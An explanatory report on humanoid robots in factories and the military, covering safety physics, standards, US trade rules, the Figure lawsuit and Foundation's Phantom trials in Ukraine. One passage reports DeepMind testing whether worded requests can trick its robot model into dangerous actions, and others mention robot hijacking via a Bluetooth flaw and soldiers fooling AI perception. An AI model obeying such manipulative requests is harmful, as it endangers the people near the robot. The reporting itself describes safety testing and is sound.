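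In November 2026 Google DeepMind reported that Apollo 2, a humanoid made by the American company Apptronik, had sorted metal brackets on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. The robot ran a new AI model, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) calls DeepMind's most capable vision-language-action model. At one plant in Hungary and one in Germany, the robot took loose brackets from bins and laid them in trays in the order each car needed, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026). It also corrected gaps in the trays without help.

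This was a pilot, and at 96% the robot still needs supervision. If the figure counts single parts, a robot that handles 500 in a shift makes about 20 mistakes that somebody has to fix. Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, expects the last 4% to be difficult, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*. Parada, who leads DeepMind's robotics work, added that developers have to choose between very high accuracy at a few tasks and the ability to do many.

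Success rates are lower when a robot has to do many different things, as July 2026 results for the previous model show. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that an Apollo robot succeeded 68.4% of the time when picking things up from a table and 45.7% when picking them up from the floor. With more dexterous hands, it unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but screwed one in only 36% of the time. In DeepMind's laboratory tests, the new model's success rates were 30% to 100% higher than its predecessor's, depending on the task, which would raise a 40% success rate to between 52% and 80%.

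General-purpose language models can now control humanoids too, at least in simulation. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave nine models a simulated Unitree G1 and ten household and industrial tasks. Each model wrote and ran code to move the robot. It practised each task five times, kept only its notes and code, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of its 100 test attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43.

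All nine models walked the robot to its goal every time without moving a package. They were much worse at handling objects. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they got only five dishes into the rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that whenever a model put a box on a shelf, it pressed the box between the robot's palms without closing the fingers. In a separate experiment, seven of the nine models broke a dish at least once after being told it was fragile.

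The walking results depend on a separate controller that keeps the robot balanced. In July 2026 Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a pre-trained controller. Better control software can also improve results a lot with the same AI model. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment in which Astra used physical robot arms to stand three bottles upright. Improved controls raised its successes from 5 of 10 attempts to 10 of 10, and cut the median time per attempt from 16.6 minutes to 4.

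These results suggest that the models are better suited to military scouting than to combat. An unarmed robot scouting a building needs mainly the skills that the models already have, although the simulation had no rubble, smoke or enemies. A robot that can't reliably put a plate in a rack is unlikely to be able to clear a jammed rifle. Gemini Robotics 2.5 also runs on distant servers, as UA.News points out, so it responds with a delay and would stop working if the enemy jammed its radio link.

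### The problem with switching off a humanoid

An ordinary industrial robot arm is bolted to the floor. If someone opens the gate of its cage, a switch cuts the power and brakes hold the joints in place. Engineers trust this kind of stop because it needs hardly any software. A humanoid's motors must constantly correct its balance, so cutting the power makes it fall.

Take a robot that weighs 80 kilograms and whose centre of mass drops 0.8 metres in a fall. The fall releases

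$$E = mgh = 80 \times 9.81 \times 0.8 \approx 630 \text{ joules},$$

which is as much energy as the same robot would have if it ran into someone at 4 metres per second.

Robot standards allow far less energy than this in a collision. ISO/TS 15066, the specification for robots that work beside people, treats each part of the body as a spring. For the chest, it permits a brief force $F$ of 280 newtons and assumes a stiffness $k$ of 25,000 newtons per metre. The energy limit is therefore

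$$E_{\max} = \frac{F^2}{2k} = \frac{280^2}{2 \times 25{,}000} \approx 1.6 \text{ joules}.$$

The fall releases about 400 times as much energy as the limit allows. Much of that would go into the floor and the robot's frame, but if even 1% went into someone's chest, it would be about four times the limit.

People nearby get some warning when a humanoid falls. A stiff rod 1.75 metres long, about the height of many adult-sized humanoids, takes roughly 1.3 seconds to reach the ground if it starts from rest at a lean of five degrees. An adult who is watching can step aside in that time, but someone kneeling at a low shelf or lying on a stretcher the robot is carrying probably can't.

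One solution is to make the robot sit or crouch before the power goes off. Machine safety engineers already use stops that bring a machine to rest under control before cutting its power. But a humanoid can crouch safely only if its balance software is working, and somebody may have pressed the stop button because that software failed. Locking brakes need less software, but a robot that freezes mid-step will still topple.

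The balance software therefore becomes part of the safety system and has to be extremely reliable. Industrial robots' protective functions are commonly required to have less than one dangerous failure per million hours. To be 95% confident of this from testing alone, a maker would need about three million hours without such a failure, for instance from 1,000 robots running for 3,000 hours each. Makers of conventional machines avoid such long tests by calculating reliability from the known failure rates of switches and relays, but nobody has comparable figures for a neural network.

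A factory can also keep people away. Suppose the robot is 1.75 metres tall and walks at 1 metre per second, and a person approaches at 1.6 metres per second, the walking speed that safety standards usually assume. If the robot needs one second to stop, a rough safe distance is

$$1.75 + (1.6 + 1) \times 1 = 4.35 \text{ metres}.$$

A robot that halts whenever anyone comes within 4.35 metres can work in a large fenced area but is of little use in a corridor. This is a problem for humanoids, which are sold on their ability to fit into places made for people. Most humanoids in industry work in confined spaces, according to TAG24's *Humanoid robots manufactured abroad banned by Trump administration*.

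Gemini Robotics 2.5 checks its reasoning for dangers as the robot moves. DeepMind found that this raised the safe completion of tasks by 43% when people were nearby, according to Infobae. But a safety inspector also needs to know what the robot will do when the software fails, and smarter software doesn't solve that problem.

DeepMind also tested whether people can trick a robot into doing something dangerous with a cleverly worded request. Its model almost always refused, but press reports differ on the rate. Infobae gives 99.5%, up from 82%, and UA.News gives 98.8%, up from 73.5%. At 98.8%, about 18 of the test's 1,500 requests would still work.

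### Where the safety rules stand

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is writing ISO 25785-1, a standard for robots that have to keep balancing. BSI, the British standards body, explained why existing standards weren't enough. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks that arise when they move around. The standard for driverless factory trucks excludes machines that balance themselves, and ISO 13482, for personal care robots, doesn't apply in industry.

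ISO published a revised ISO 10218 in 2025. The revision incorporated the force and pressure limits of ISO/TS 15066, according to Humanoid Liability's *ISO 25785 humanoid safety standards*. Those limits can therefore apply to a factory humanoid's arms and hands, but none have yet been written for its legs.

The new standard covers only industrial settings and is at the committee draft stage, when national experts comment on the text, according to ISO's *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. Novanta, which sells robot parts and belongs to the working group, says in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable. On that schedule, the standard should be finished in mid-2028. Humanoid Liability estimates 2027, which looks optimistic.

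According to DIN, the German standards body, the European version of the standard does not cover conditions such as extreme climates, underground use and places with explosive dust or gas. These omissions are reasonable for a factory standard, but they mean that even a fully compliant humanoid would not be certified as safe in a cellar or a burning fuel depot.

In the European Union, the law will take effect before the standard is ready. The Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive, applies from 20 January 2027. It requires machines to be stable enough not to fall over in use, and emergency stops to end the danger quickly "without creating additional risks". A humanoid that collapses when someone presses the button would seem to fail both requirements. Makers usually show compliance by following a European standard that the EU has formally recognised. If ISO 25785-1 keeps to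 its timetable, humanoid makers will have no such standard for about 18 months and will have to convince inspectors that each robot complies.

The regulation keeps the 2006 directive's exclusion for weapons and for machines specially designed and built for military or police purposes, so the exclusion does not loosen the earlier rules.

The United States has no federal workplace rule specifically for robots. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration relies mainly on employers' general duty to protect workers from serious known hazards, and voluntary standards help show which hazards an employer should have known about. Federal workplace safety rules exclude military personnel and "uniquely military equipment, systems, and operations". If a commercial humanoid moved boxes at an air base, a civilian mechanic there would probably still have some protection under these rules, while a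 service member working beside the same robot would depend on the Air Force's own safety rules.

### Civilian protections in combat

Some safety features would make a combat robot useless or easy to defeat, but a supply robot could keep most of them.

| Protection | Problem in combat | Could a supply robot keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on force | The robot can't break down a door or drag a wounded soldier | Mostly, with a stronger mode for heavy loads |
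| A stop button that anyone can press | An enemy can press it | Yes on a base; near the front it might need a coded radio signal |
| Slowing down or stopping near people | An enemy can block the robot by standing in front of it | Yes |
| Stopping when the radio link fails | A jammer becomes an off switch | Yes, if it can sit down safely first |
| Warning lights and sounds | They reveal where the robot is | Yes, with a switch to turn them off |

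Public safety rules and military needs conflict most over the stop button. Anyone near a factory robot has a right to stop it, including a visitor who has never seen one, but an army wants only its own side to be able to stop a robot in a fight. Civilians nearby would also lose that ability, because the robot cannot easily tell them from enemies.

Force limits conflict with combat less than they seem to. A humanoid spends far more time next to its own unit than next to the enemy, mostly while soldiers load, repair and transport it. For nearly all of that time, those soldiers would want its force limited and a safe stop available. An army could switch these protections off for a raid and back on afterwards, which would be a much narrower exception than a blanket exemption.

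But a switch creates a new danger, because many of these protections are software settings, and a maker that sells to both markets could ship the same program to everyone with the combat mode hidden. A thief, a hacker or a careless technician might then turn it on in a warehouse. A maker can reduce that risk by leaving the combat code out of civilian robots, but it would then have to maintain two versions of the program.

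### What makers stand to gain

Humanoid companies have raised a lot of money and sold few robots. The sector consists mostly of pilot projects with limited revenue, according to Sacra's *Google Shadow Robotics Partnership*, so an early customer is very valuable. An army can be a better early customer than a warehouse. A warehouse owner will compare the robot's price with a worker's wages, while an army may pay far more for a machine that goes where a soldier might die. A company that is short of cash also has little reason to be selective about who funds its research. LeBlanc has sued Foundation, the company he co-founded, and his complaints include missed payrolls, according to Focal News' *Foundation Cofounder Sues SoMa Robotics Startup, Alleging Fraud and Unpaid Wages* (2026).

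Defence money can also pay for parts that civilian buyers will use later, such as stronger hands, longer-lasting batteries and legs that can handle stairs.

Sacra argues that training time in real workplaces is the scarcest resource in humanoid robotics. Google has invested in Apptronik and made Apollo the only humanoid platform for its Gemini models, and pilots such as the one at Mercedes-Benz provide those models with data from real factories. Recordings of a robot lifting crates in a factory would also help train a robot to lift ammunition boxes, and vice versa. A factory owner who lets a robot maker record everything may therefore help to train a military machine, unless the contract forbids it. Nobody has shown that this has happened with data from Mercedes-Benz. Sharing data between civilian and military robots could also improve public safety, because a robot that has learned not to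 fall on a muddy track is less likely to fall in a shop.

AI and robot companies have used competition with China both to oppose rules and to ask for them. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield AI companies from state laws, arguing that a patchwork of them would help Chinese competitors. Robot makers lobbied Washington for months to act against cheap Chinese humanoids before they reached American factories, according to Semafor's *FCC ban on new Chinese robots poses challenges for US firms*. Companies gain from both positions, by lowering their own costs or raising those of their rivals.

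Some commercial incentives favour stronger safety rules. Agility Robotics and Boston Dynamics, for example, have supported the work on ISO 25785-1. Customers and insurers are unlikely to let humanoids work outside fenced areas until a recognised standard defines "safe", and humanoids kept behind fences compete with much cheaper robot arms.

### The lawsuit against Figure

Figure AI is a Californian humanoid maker last valued at $39 billion. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued the company in federal court in November 2025, accusing it of putting speed ahead of safety. He says Figure dismissed him that September after he warned its chief executive, Brett Adcock, and its chief engineer that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. Thubron reports in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* that Gruendel also says a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch-deep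 gash into a steel refrigerator door.

In his most serious claim, Gruendel says he prepared a safety plan for a presentation to two investors, and that Figure "gutted" the plan in the same month that it closed a large funding round. He thinks this could amount to fraud. Figure replied that it had dismissed him for poor performance and would disprove his "falsehoods" in court.

The lawsuit still featured in Modern Robotics & A.I.'s December 2026 profile of Adcock, *Leader spotlight* (2026). There appears to have been no public verdict or settlement by then, so the claims remain unproven. Gruendel is seeking damages and so has an interest in making the robots sound frightening. But the gash and the changes to the safety plan are specific enough that documents and witnesses should be able to confirm or refute them.

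Figure also promised in its founding plan, written by Adcock, not to place humanoids in military or defence applications or in any role that required harming people. This is stricter than the robot makers' 2022 pledge, which still allowed them to sell unarmed robots to armies. But it is only a company policy, and Figure could drop it as Google dropped its own.

If Gruendel is right, the pressure to cut safety work came from investors and a race to market, so a ban on military sales wouldn't have prevented it. A binding safety standard might have, because Figure would have had to show an outsider a safety plan that met the standard, regardless of what it told investors.

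### The Action Plan and the order on state laws

America's AI Action Plan, published by the Trump administration in July 2025, treats AI development as a race the United States must win and recommends removing regulations that slow it down. It advises federal agencies that fund AI projects to consider a state's AI rules and to limit funding if those rules might make the money less effective. It also recommends investing in robotics and drones and setting up a virtual proving ground for the Pentagon's autonomous systems.

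The plan didn't repeal any robot safety standard, and parts of it could make robots safer. It calls for better ways to test AI models and for research into why they behave as they do and how to control them. But it doesn't propose any rules for machines that work near people. The United States had few such rules before the plan, and that mostly didn't change.

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considers too burdensome. States with laws on that list could lose some federal money for broadband. The order also directed officials to draft a law that would replace state AI rules with a single national framework, but leave some areas to the states, such as child safety and their own use of AI.

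An executive order can't cancel a state law without action by Congress or a court. Humanoids weren't the order's main target either, since most state AI laws deal with matters such as chatbots, faked images and automated hiring decisions. If a robot falls on someone in a shop, the victim can still sue under ordinary state product liability law, which predates AI.

The order matters more for laws that states haven't passed yet. In 2023 Massachusetts lawmakers, with support from Boston Dynamics, introduced a bill to ban the sale and use of armed robots, with exceptions for the military and its contractors. A state could likewise require AI-controlled robots to have a stop that doesn't make them fall. Federal lawyers might leave such a law alone because it concerns physical safety, or they might call it a burdensome AI law. That uncertainty could deter state legislators, even though Congress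 has not passed its own safety law for humanoids.

There is a fair argument for one good national rule, because a maker that had to design 50 different emergency stops would waste money and workers would get confused. But removing a state law before a national one exists leaves the public with less protection than before.

### The limits on imported humanoids

On 28 July 2026 the same administration made one rule for civilian robots much stricter. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves equipment that uses radio, added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to its list of security risks. Devices on the list can't get FCC approval, which a humanoid with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth generally needs before it can be sold in the United States. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* (2026) gives the reasons: foreign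 governments might spy on Americans through the robots or take control of the robots remotely, and the country might come to depend on foreign suppliers.

The rule's definition of "foreign" is unexpectedly broad. It comes from the Buy American rules for government purchases, as Conventus Law explains. A robot counts as domestic only if its maker assembles it in the United States and American parts make up more than 65% of the cost of its components, a threshold that rises to 75% in 2029. A robot built in California around Chinese motors could easily count as foreign.

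The rule has large gaps, some of them deliberate. It covers only new models, so people can keep using robots they already own, and shops can keep selling models the FCC has already approved. Robots imported purely for research are exempt, according to Digital Trends' *The US is trying to kick foreign robots out*. Quartz (2026) reported that sales to the federal government and its use of the robots are also exempt, even though the rule is about national security. The FCC doesn't regulate the government's own radio equipment, and other laws restrict what the Pentagon can buy from Chinese companies.

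According to TAG24, the White House task force behind the decision cited a French programmer, Sammy Azdoufal, who reportedly accessed data from thousands of robot vacuum cleaners made by the Chinese company DJI. A hijacked vacuum cleaner mainly threatens privacy, but a humanoid could injure someone. The security worry is real, since researchers showed in 2025 that a Bluetooth flaw let attackers take over several Unitree robots, including the G1, and that an infected robot could infect others nearby.

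But the place of manufacture is a crude test of security. The rule doesn't require anyone to inspect an American robot's software, which could have the same Bluetooth flaw. It also doesn't cover falls, crushing hands or emergency stops. An American humanoid that falls on the nearest person when someone cuts its power can go on sale, while a foreign one that sits down gently needs conditional approval from the Pentagon. That approval depends on national security risks, so the Pentagon has no obvious reason to ask how the robot falls.

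Makers may keep sending updates to robots that the FCC has already approved until at least 1 January 2029, according to Security Affairs' *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks*. This part of the rule does protect the public directly, because blocking updates would have left known flaws unfixed in thousands of robots. If the permission ends in 2029, owners of older Chinese robots will face the same problem.

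The rule may also slow the American companies it is supposed to help. Chinese makers accounted for nearly 90% of the humanoids sold worldwide in 2025, and founders told reporters that the 65% threshold was almost impossible to meet because many motors and sensors were too expensive or unavailable at home, according to Digital Trends. The research firm IDC estimated that the limits could cut American humanoid revenue by 58% (Ganglani, 2026, *Washington's robot curbs could slash the U.S.'s humanoid robotics revenue by 58%*). Agility Robotics still welcomed the rule because it expects protection from cheaper Chinese rivals. Kim Tae-hwang, a professor of international trade at Myongji University in South Korea, said Washington most likely wanted to close a technology gap and protect its own industry (Korea JoongAng Daily, *With Chinese humanoid robots banned from U.S., can Atlas chart a path*).

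Fewer humanoids on sale would probably mean fewer accidents in the short run, because fewer people would be near one. In the longer run, safety could get worse, because a maker with less civilian income has less to spend on safe stops and more reason to look for defence contracts, where the buyer may not ask for such features.

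## Armies test humanoid robots, 2023 to 2026

Several leading humanoid makers have promised not to arm their robots. Foundation Future Industries, the San Francisco company that makes the Phantom, disagrees. Its chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, considers it dangerous that more firms aren't following its lead, according to Corbyn's *Could humanoid robots be heading for the battlefield?* Foundation has sent two robots to a war zone and publicised $24 million of Pentagon contracts. But it had deployed only about 10 robots by September 2026, according to *Forget Robot Workers, This Company Wants to Build Soldiers*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times.

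### Where the $24 million came from

Pathak founded the company in April 2024 with LeBlanc and the investor Arjun Sethi. Later that year Foundation bought Boardwalk Robotics, a spin-off of the non-profit Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC). Boardwalk had government research contracts and a humanoid called Alex, which became the basis of the Phantom MK-1.

Foundation inherited several of the contracts in its $24 million Pentagon deal from Boardwalk and got others through IHMC, according to IBTimes UK's *Eric Trump-Backed Military Robot Startup Touted $24M Pentagon Deal*. Semafor and Fox Business' *Eric Trump-backed robot startup lands $24M Pentagon deal to compete with China* described the $24 million as a deal Foundation had recently won. The contracts pay for feasibility tests in inspection, logistics and weapons handling for the Army, Navy and Air Force, as Thubron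 explains in *A Trump-linked startup is sending humanoid robots to the Ukraine battlefield*, but not for a fleet of robots. Foundation was also preparing tests with the Marine Corps in which robots would place explosives on doors, according to bzh.life's *В Україну відправили двох гуманоїдних роботів Phantom*, a summary of a TIME article.

Eric Trump's role as investor and chief strategy adviser turned these fairly small contracts into a political dispute. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, called them "corruption in plain sight" and asked whether the Pentagon was a cash machine for the president's children, as quoted in The Deep Dive's *Corruption In Plain Sight*. Foundation replied that Eric Trump had invested before he became an adviser and shared its aim of returning manufacturing to the United States, according to RFID世界网's *这家机器人公司拟向俄乌战场部署人形机器人士兵* (2026). The White House denied any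 conflict of interest, according to TRANSCEND Media Service's *War of Aggression on Iran* (2026). Although Eric Trump was chief strategy adviser, his spokesperson said he had no part in the company's contract negotiations, management or strategic decisions.

The history of the contracts weakens Warren's charge, because a contract that Boardwalk won before late 2024 can't have been a favour to a man whose role at Foundation became public in 2026. But Foundation's reply doesn't address a more serious worry, that it could get a much larger order without facing a rival. The Deep Dive explains that one contract has "Phase III" status under a federal research programme for small businesses. The Pentagon can legally give such a company follow-on work without a new open competition, and routinely does, because the earlier rounds count as the competition.

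In August 2026, Warren and other lawmakers asked the Pentagon's inspector general to identify awards to companies with ties to the Trump family (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). Nobody has shown that such ties have affected a safety review of the Phantom. Still, an official who had to reject the robot would know that its maker's politically connected adviser might complain.

### Two robots in Ukraine

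Foundation sent two Phantom MK-1 robots to an undisclosed place in Ukraine in February 2026 and calls this the first operational use of humanoids in a war zone, according to DonanımHaber's *Savaş alanında yeni dönem*. The American government backed the tests and Ukrainian officials took part, Ukrinform's *US start-up plans to send new humanoid military robots to Ukraine* reports. The robots practised reconnaissance and picking up supplies, but РБК-Україна's *Роботи вже воюють в Україні* says they mostly carried ammunition and food to positions under fire.

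Nearly everything known about the results comes from Foundation, whose managers called the tests a success. Ukraine's defence ministry declined to comment and the Pentagon did not comment, according to Головне в Україні's *В Україні випробовують гуманоїдів для війни проти Росії*. None of these accounts gives the number of trips, the distances or how often the robots fell.

The MK-1's limitations give reason to doubt that the robots did much under fire. When Corbyn visited Foundation in June, the MK-1 she saw had no battery, wasn't waterproof and couldn't get up after a fall. Other accounts mention a battery, and Génération-NT's *Oubliez Terminator, voici le Phantom MK1, le soldat robot de demain !* puts its life at two to three hours, so Foundation may have shown her a laboratory version that runs on a cable. The inability to stand up is the bigger problem. If the robot trips on the way to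 a trench, soldiers have to abandon it or expose themselves to danger by walking out to lift the 80-kilogram machine that was supposed to protect them.

Foundation seems to have learned from the tests. They showed that a field robot needs stronger joints, a longer battery life and the ability to get up by itself, according to РБК-Украина's *Испытания в Украине помогли усовершенствовать робота Phantom MK2*. Laboratory tests can miss these needs, so even a pilot with two fragile robots was probably worth running.

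Accounts differ on whether Foundation has begun testing weapons in Ukraine. Pathak told Corbyn that the American pilot programme involves handling weapons but not firing them, and that weaponisation is part of the testing in Ukraine. But РБК-Украина describes the Ukrainian tests as non-combat, and Pathak told Euronews in July that weapons tests might start in 2027. None of the accounts describes a Phantom firing a shot in Ukraine. Most likely, Foundation plans to test weapons there but hasn't yet.

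Pathak's position on human control is also looser than the company's usual statement that a person will make the final decision to fire. He told Corbyn that humans should approve lethal force except where autonomous fire might prevent a catastrophe. He also sees situations in which human authorisation matters less. Almost any commander under attack could claim to be preventing a catastrophe, so a contract or law would have to define the term quite narrowly.

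### How the Phantom decides what to do

An AI system called Cortex directs the Phantom. A person gives Cortex a goal, such as mapping the inside of a building. Foundation has already trained it for such goals with videos, images and text. One AI model interprets the goal and makes a plan. A second, called a world model, predicts how each movement will affect the surroundings, for instance that a door will swing when the robot pushes it. Foundation trains the world model on internet videos and on the robot's own experience, which is why Corbyn found the robot playing with children's coloured blocks.

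Foundation says that the latest version, Cortex II, may need only 60 demonstrations to learn a task. That would help a unit teach its robot to load a particular truck, but it wouldn't necessarily prepare the robot for a situation that nobody had demonstrated. Robert Griffin, who works on humanoids at IHMC, told Corbyn that autonomous systems can't yet handle open-ended uncertainty, such as jumping through a window of unknown height into an unfamiliar room. He added that soldiers have fooled AI systems by somersaulting or putting cardboard boxes over their heads.

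If a soldier under a box can pass for an object, software might also mistake a frightened civilian who behaves strangely for a fighter. This is a good reason to limit the first uses to supplies and mapping, where a misjudgment is less likely to kill someone.

### How much the Phantom can carry

Published figures for the MK-1's payload range from 20 to 40 kilograms. Assembly Magazine's *Start-up Aims to Make Humanoid Robots for Military* (2025) gives a maximum of 44 pounds (20 kilograms), and accounts of the Ukraine tests give the same figure. DonanımHaber, drawing on the Euronews interview, gives 25 to 30 kilograms. Génération-NT reports that the robot can lift 36 kilograms, and the Wall Street Journal reports that it can carry 40.

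The higher figures may describe what the robot can lift while standing, and the lower ones what it can carry while walking. A gap of that size would be normal for a legged robot, because at every step one leg has to support both the robot and its load. The 40-kilogram figure could also refer to the next model, which Thubron reported would carry twice as much as the first. Foundation hasn't published a test that would explain the difference. Twenty kilograms, slightly less than the weight of a full 20-litre water container, is the safest figure to use because it's the one associated with the field tests.

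Foundation unveiled the second model, the Phantom MKII, on 18 November 2026. According to 이's *자기 몸무게만큼 짐 운반…90kg '괴력 휴머노이드'* (2026), it is about 183 centimetres tall, weighs 88 kilograms, can carry 90 and runs for four to six hours. Its IP67 rating means it keeps out dust and should survive a short time under water. These are the maker's figures, and the robot will almost certainly run for less time when carrying its own weight through mud than when unloaded on a flat floor. But if the figures are roughly right, the MKII fixes several of the faults that made the MK-1 unsuitable for a battlefield.

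### Ten robots instead of 10,000

In December 2025 Foundation planned to build 10,000 robots in 2026 and 40,000 in 2027. By September 2026 it had deployed roughly 10. Its factory can make only 300 to 500 robots a year, which is at most 5% of the 2026 target. Pathak admitted to the Wall Street Journal that some of the earlier goals were "pretty ambitious".

Foundation leases each robot for $100,000 a year. 24 Канал's *США планують масово виробляти гуманоїдних роботів, які підуть попереду солдатів* cites a Reuters figure of about $300,000 per robot for government buyers, but notes that Euronews reported a price close to the commercial one. Foundation hopes to eventually build robots for less than $20,000 each, which assumes far higher production than it has now.

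Foundation has run out of money to pay its staff. In August 2026 it paid them late, and it then missed the 30 October payroll, according to UA.News' *Foundation failed to pay salaries, CEO borrowed $4.6 million from company*, which draws on CNBC. Its CEO, Pathak, had borrowed $4.6 million from the company in 2025 to buy a house. He told employees that the loan had nothing to do with the shortage and that he expected to pay them when an investment from the South Korean conglomerate Base Group arrived, according to Mint's *After missing salary, employees at Indian-origin CEO's robotic soldier startup*. IBTimes UK's *Crisis at Eric Trump-Backed Robot Startup as Workers Lose Health Insurance* reports that staff learned on 20 November, two days after the MKII's launch, that they had lost their health insurance, and that many were looking for other jobs. Foundation plans to start producing the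 MKII in early 2027, but it may not have the engineers or the money to do so.

### The Army's contest

The US military has also looked for humanoids without relying on a single company. In December 2023 it set up the Humanoid Community of Collaboration, which brings together the armed services to study military uses for these robots. In 2025 the Army launched a contest called xTechHumanoid, seeking robots for uses including reconnaissance, clearing obstacles, handling dangerous materials, and attack and defence in cities.

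The contest drew 103 entries, from which the Army chose 10 finalists. Nine of them showed their work at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia, on 9 and 10 September 2026, and the judges picked five winners the next day, according to the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал. Only one of the five, IHMC's Alex, was a complete humanoid. The other four make parts or software:

- ACEs Group designed a power system that ranges from large field batteries to the battery inside a robot.
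- Hydroplane built a compact mobile generator for places where supply lines have broken down.
- RAS Labs makes fingertips that sense pressure and slipping, so that a hand can adjust its grip.
- Velocity Explorations writes software that lets a robot listen to a unit's radio traffic and turn a commander's orders into actions.

The U.S. Army's *xTechHumanoid competition militarizes humanoid technology for Soldiers* describes contest rules that allowed up to two winners with complete humanoids and up to three with subsystems. In the end, one winner had a complete humanoid and four had subsystems, which suggests that the judges found only one complete robot good enough for a prize. Both power companies won because a humanoid drains its battery quickly and an army can't count on having electricity near the front.

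Velocity's software could save a soldier from steering the robot with a joystick, but it would also create a safety problem. A robot that takes orders by radio must distinguish its commander from an enemy who has broken into the channel. It must also distinguish orders from remarks, because a sergeant who says that somebody should blow the door open may not be giving the robot an order.

### Alex and the Army's wish list

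Alex is about 179 centimetres tall and weighs 85 kilograms. The motors in its 29 joints give way when pushed, which helps it survive knocks. It also has some ballistic protection and combines AI with human control, according to TechSpot's *US Army backs humanoid robot with ballistic protection for future battlefield missions* (2026). IHMC designed it to work on stairs and rubble and to enter dangerous buildings before people do. The prize is evidence that the judges liked Alex, but it doesn't show that the robot works reliably, because neither TechSpot nor 24 Канал reports a success rate for the demonstration or how often Alex fell.

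The Army's wish list was far more demanding than anything IHMC has published about Alex.

| | Army's wish list | Alex | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 28 mph (12.5 m/s) | About 1.5 m/s | 8 times |
| Load | 50 lb (23 kg) | About 15 kg | 1.5 times |
| Endurance | 24 hours | About 2 hours | 12 times |

The gap in load is small, and Foundation says the MKII has more than closed it. Speed matters most under fire. Alex would need 33 seconds to cross a 50-metre street, while a robot that met the wish list would need four. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026, a few robots beat Usain Bolt's time over 100 metres, averaging more than 10 metres per second, but they ran in a straight line on a track and carried no load.

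Endurance is the hardest target, because it depends on how much energy a battery can store. DonanımHaber gives the second Phantom's battery capacity as 3 kilowatt-hours. If that lasts four to six hours, the robot uses 500 to 750 watts on average, and 24 hours would take

$$24 \text{ h} \times (0.5 \text{ to } 0.75 \text{ kW}) = 12 \text{ to } 18 \text{ kWh}.$$

A good lithium-ion battery pack stores roughly 0.2 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, so the robot would need 60 to 90 kilograms of batteries, which is nearly all it can carry. Swapping batteries during the day would solve the weight problem, but somebody would then have to bring charged batteries to the front, and the robot was meant to do that kind of delivery work.

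Engineers can therefore come close to some of the Army's targets separately, but they can't yet meet them all in one robot. The National Research Council committee that examined PETMAN in 2008 reached a similar conclusion about it.

### Humanoids against tracks, wheels and four legs

Ukraine already uses ground robots at scale for the kind of work the Phantom did in a pilot. They mostly bring supplies forward and wounded soldiers back. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in April 2026 that they had carried out more than 22,000 missions in three months, or about 240 a day.

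A tracked robot does this work better than a humanoid on almost every measure. Ukraine's TerMIT carries about 300 kilograms and costs roughly $15,000, so one year's lease of a Phantom would buy six of them. An MK-1 with a 20-kilogram load would need 15 trips to deliver what a TerMIT carries in one, and an MKII would need four. THeMIS, a larger tracked vehicle from Estonia, can carry more than a tonne and run for up to 15 hours with a hybrid engine. A tracked robot also stays upright when it loses power, so a wounded soldier lying on it doesn't fall off.

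Humanoids are also harder to keep working because they have so many joints. Suppose each motor has a 1% chance of failing on a mission. The chance that at least one of Alex's 29 joints fails is then

$$1 - 0.99^{29} \approx 25\%,$$

compared with about 2% for a tracked vehicle with two drive motors. The 1% is invented, and a humanoid can manage without some joints, such as a wrist. But a failed knee would probably end the mission. According to Génération-NT, Foundation once had to rebuild an MK-1 after merely transporting it.

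Humanoids make more sense where tracked robots can't go and the job needs hands, such as on a ship with ladders and watertight doors or in a bunker with a narrow stairway and a jammed hatch. Juo-Min Chou, a researcher at Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research, told Reuters that having two hands and two feet could in theory let one robot move, climb and handle objects. But for simple scouting and supply missions, she expects four-legged, tracked or wheeled robots to be cheaper and easier to use in large numbers.

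Robot dogs are the most serious competitors to humanoids indoors. Dean Fankhauser of the robotics advisory firm Robozaps told Corbyn that they climb stairs and cross rough ground more quickly and efficiently than humanoids. A dog with an arm on its back can also open many ordinary doors. That leaves humanoids with jobs that require two strong hands at human height, climbing a ladder, or using a tool that nobody wants to redesign, such as setting an explosive charge on a door. There are enough of these jobs to justify research, but probably not the army of hundreds of thousands of humanoids that Pathak imagines.

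The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) similarly concludes of humanoids in general that other robots can do many of their jobs more effectively, and that copying the full range of human movement adds cost and complexity without guaranteeing better performance. The average price of a humanoid was as high as $200,000 in 2024. According to the review, some humanoids are ready for simple assembly and inspection, but major technical problems must be solved before humanoids can work safely among the public.

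One of those problems is a lack of training data. Language models learn from trillions of words or parts of words, whereas the largest collections of robot data hold about a million recorded attempts at tasks. Simulated data is cheaper, but simulations leave out much of the disorder of real places. An army that wants a robot to search bombed houses would therefore need recordings from places very similar to them, and collecting those recordings is dangerous.

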